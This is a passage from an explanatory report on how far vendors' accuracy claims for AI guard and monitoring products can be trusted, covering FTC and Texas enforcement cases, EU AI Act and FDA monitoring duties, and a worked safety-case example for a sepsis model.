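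CrowdStrike's *AIDR* claims that the company's product "stops" prompt injection and jailbreaks across more than 200 techniques. CrowdStrike already tracks these techniques, so the number measures how much the company knows about past attacks. The company is more careful on its page for Falcon Guardian, which says that the product detects such attacks and "can block" them. Help Net Security's *Arcjet enables inline defense against prompt injection in production AI systems* describes a competing feature as "designed to stop" attacks, a claim about purpose that could be true even if the feature often failed.

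An exaggerated claim can do harm even if the product works, because a buyer who believes it may use AI in more places. If a guard halves the risk per conversation but the company then holds three times as many conversations, total harm rises by half:

$$3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$$

The company might also give its agent access to email or payments, which would make each successful attack more damaging. CrowdStrike's page for Falcon Guardian promotes ready-made guardrails under the heading "Adopt and innovate faster". Faster adoption may be worth a lot to a customer, but the customer should count the extra exposure as well as the lower risk per use.

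David C fears that as companies add generative AI to most applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. By the time SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, databases had become a core part of many websites, but few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. This history shows that an industry can deploy a technology faster than it secures it, but it doesn't show that vendors' claims were the cause.

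### The Workado case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive advertising. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, about the same as guessing at random.

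The company had claimed that it used blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material, to develop the tool. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing. The model may have done much better on student essays than on blogs, just as the carmaker's model did better by day than at night. A buyer who sees "98%" without conditions will naturally assume it applies to their own text.

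Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, lets Workado advertise how well its AI detection products work only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence and report on its compliance. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) explains that the FTC cannot impose a fine for a first violation of the law it relied on. Once the order was final, each further violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

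The order binds only Workado, but other vendors can learn from it. They would need to test a product before advertising its accuracy. An internal benchmark might count as competent and reliable evidence if it were sound and covered what buyers would take the claim to mean. A vendor that claims to detect 99% of "prompt attacks" should therefore have tested its product on more than a single, easy kind of attack.

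Vendors that sell only to other companies face the same standard. Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) that many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims involve marketing to businesses. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use, which could matter to a vendor that sells its guard through resellers. She adds that an advertising industry body has objected to productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

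### Other cases about accuracy

The FTC has settled with two other companies over claims about AI products. It alleged that Evolv made false claims about its security screening system, and that IntelliVision made false, misleading or unsupported claims that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. Like "safe", "free of bias" is an absolute claim, and a vendor would need good results for every relevant group to support it.

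In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. To support such a rate with 95% confidence, reviewers able to recognise severe errors would have to check about 300,000 representative summaries and find none. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them.

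None of these four products was a model monitor. Fleischaker mentions no case about a monitor either, but her article covers trends and doesn't list every case, so there could be one.

### Legal duties to monitor

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in use, whatever the providers advertise. High-risk systems include those that assess people's credit and many of those in medical devices. Under Article 72 (Chapter IX), providers must collect and review experience from systems in use so that they can tell when they need to correct or prevent a problem. They must also include a written monitoring plan in each system's technical documentation.

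This duty is in addition to the requirements a system must meet before release, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A bank can't make up for a poor test result by promising to monitor the model closely.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans |
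| 2 December 2027 | The main high-risk rules begin for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules begin for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

It's less clear when Article 72 itself starts to have an effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the article's duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. But the rules for classifying those products as high-risk don't begin until 2028, and without them it's hard to see which systems the duties would cover. So 2028 seems more likely in practice.

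Most systems in use before the high-risk rules begin will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redoing paperwork for old products, but a model that nobody changes can still get worse, as Kopanitsa's four hospital models did. EU rules on medical devices still apply to such models.

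The amendments also contain a rule that directly affects guard models. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction mentions prompt guardrails and content filters as examples. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The provider has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a good score on a fixed test might not be enough. EU legislators have accepted risk reduction as a standard here, but regulators and courts must decide how much is sufficient.

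In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to gather feedback on devices after sale. The FDA can also order studies of some higher-risk devices already on the market. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan that sets out in advance how a manufacturer may change a model and how it will test each change.

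These rules add to the evidence a manufacturer needs before selling a device. They don't require manufacturers to measure every model's accuracy continuously, so a manufacturer could follow them and still miss a slow decline.

### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have a more demanding way to support a claim that a system is safe. They write a safety case, which consists of a claim about a named system in a named use, an argument for the claim, and the evidence behind each step of the argument. This one is for an invented sepsis model:

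| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 2 of the model, on the adult wards of one hospital, for one year |
| Claim | The model will miss no more than 5% of sepsis cases |
| Argument | It missed 3% in a recent test, patients will stay similar, and staff will fix or replace it quickly if it gets worse |
| Evidence | Results for 1,200 labelled cases from this hospital, and a drill that timed the staff's response to an alarm |
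| Monitor's role | To check for drift every day, and for missed cases as diagnoses arrive |

The monitor supports the part of the argument about what happens after the test. Suppose the hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month, and the model suddenly starts to miss 30% of them. If the hospital takes a month to notice and fix this, the model misses 30 cases in that month and 33 in the other eleven months. The total is 63 out of 1,200, or 5.25%, which is over the limit. If the hospital takes only half a month, the total is about 50 cases, or 4.1%, and the claim holds.

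The hospital therefore needs evidence about how long detection and response take. Labels for Kopanitsa's sepsis model usually took 3 to 14 days to arrive, so half a month would leave little time to act. The argument also assumes that such failures happen at most once a year and are no worse than this one. If either assumption is wrong, the model could exceed the limit even if the monitor works as intended.

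The people who write a safety case usually want their system approved, so someone independent should look for gaps in the argument. The hospital also has to revise the case when the supplier updates the model or the hospital starts using it on children's wards.

The monitor's vendor could contribute some of the evidence, such as how quickly its product detected similar failures in tests. But the vendor doesn't know how accurate the sepsis model is on this hospital's patients or how fast the night staff respond to an alarm, so it can't make the claim for the hospital.
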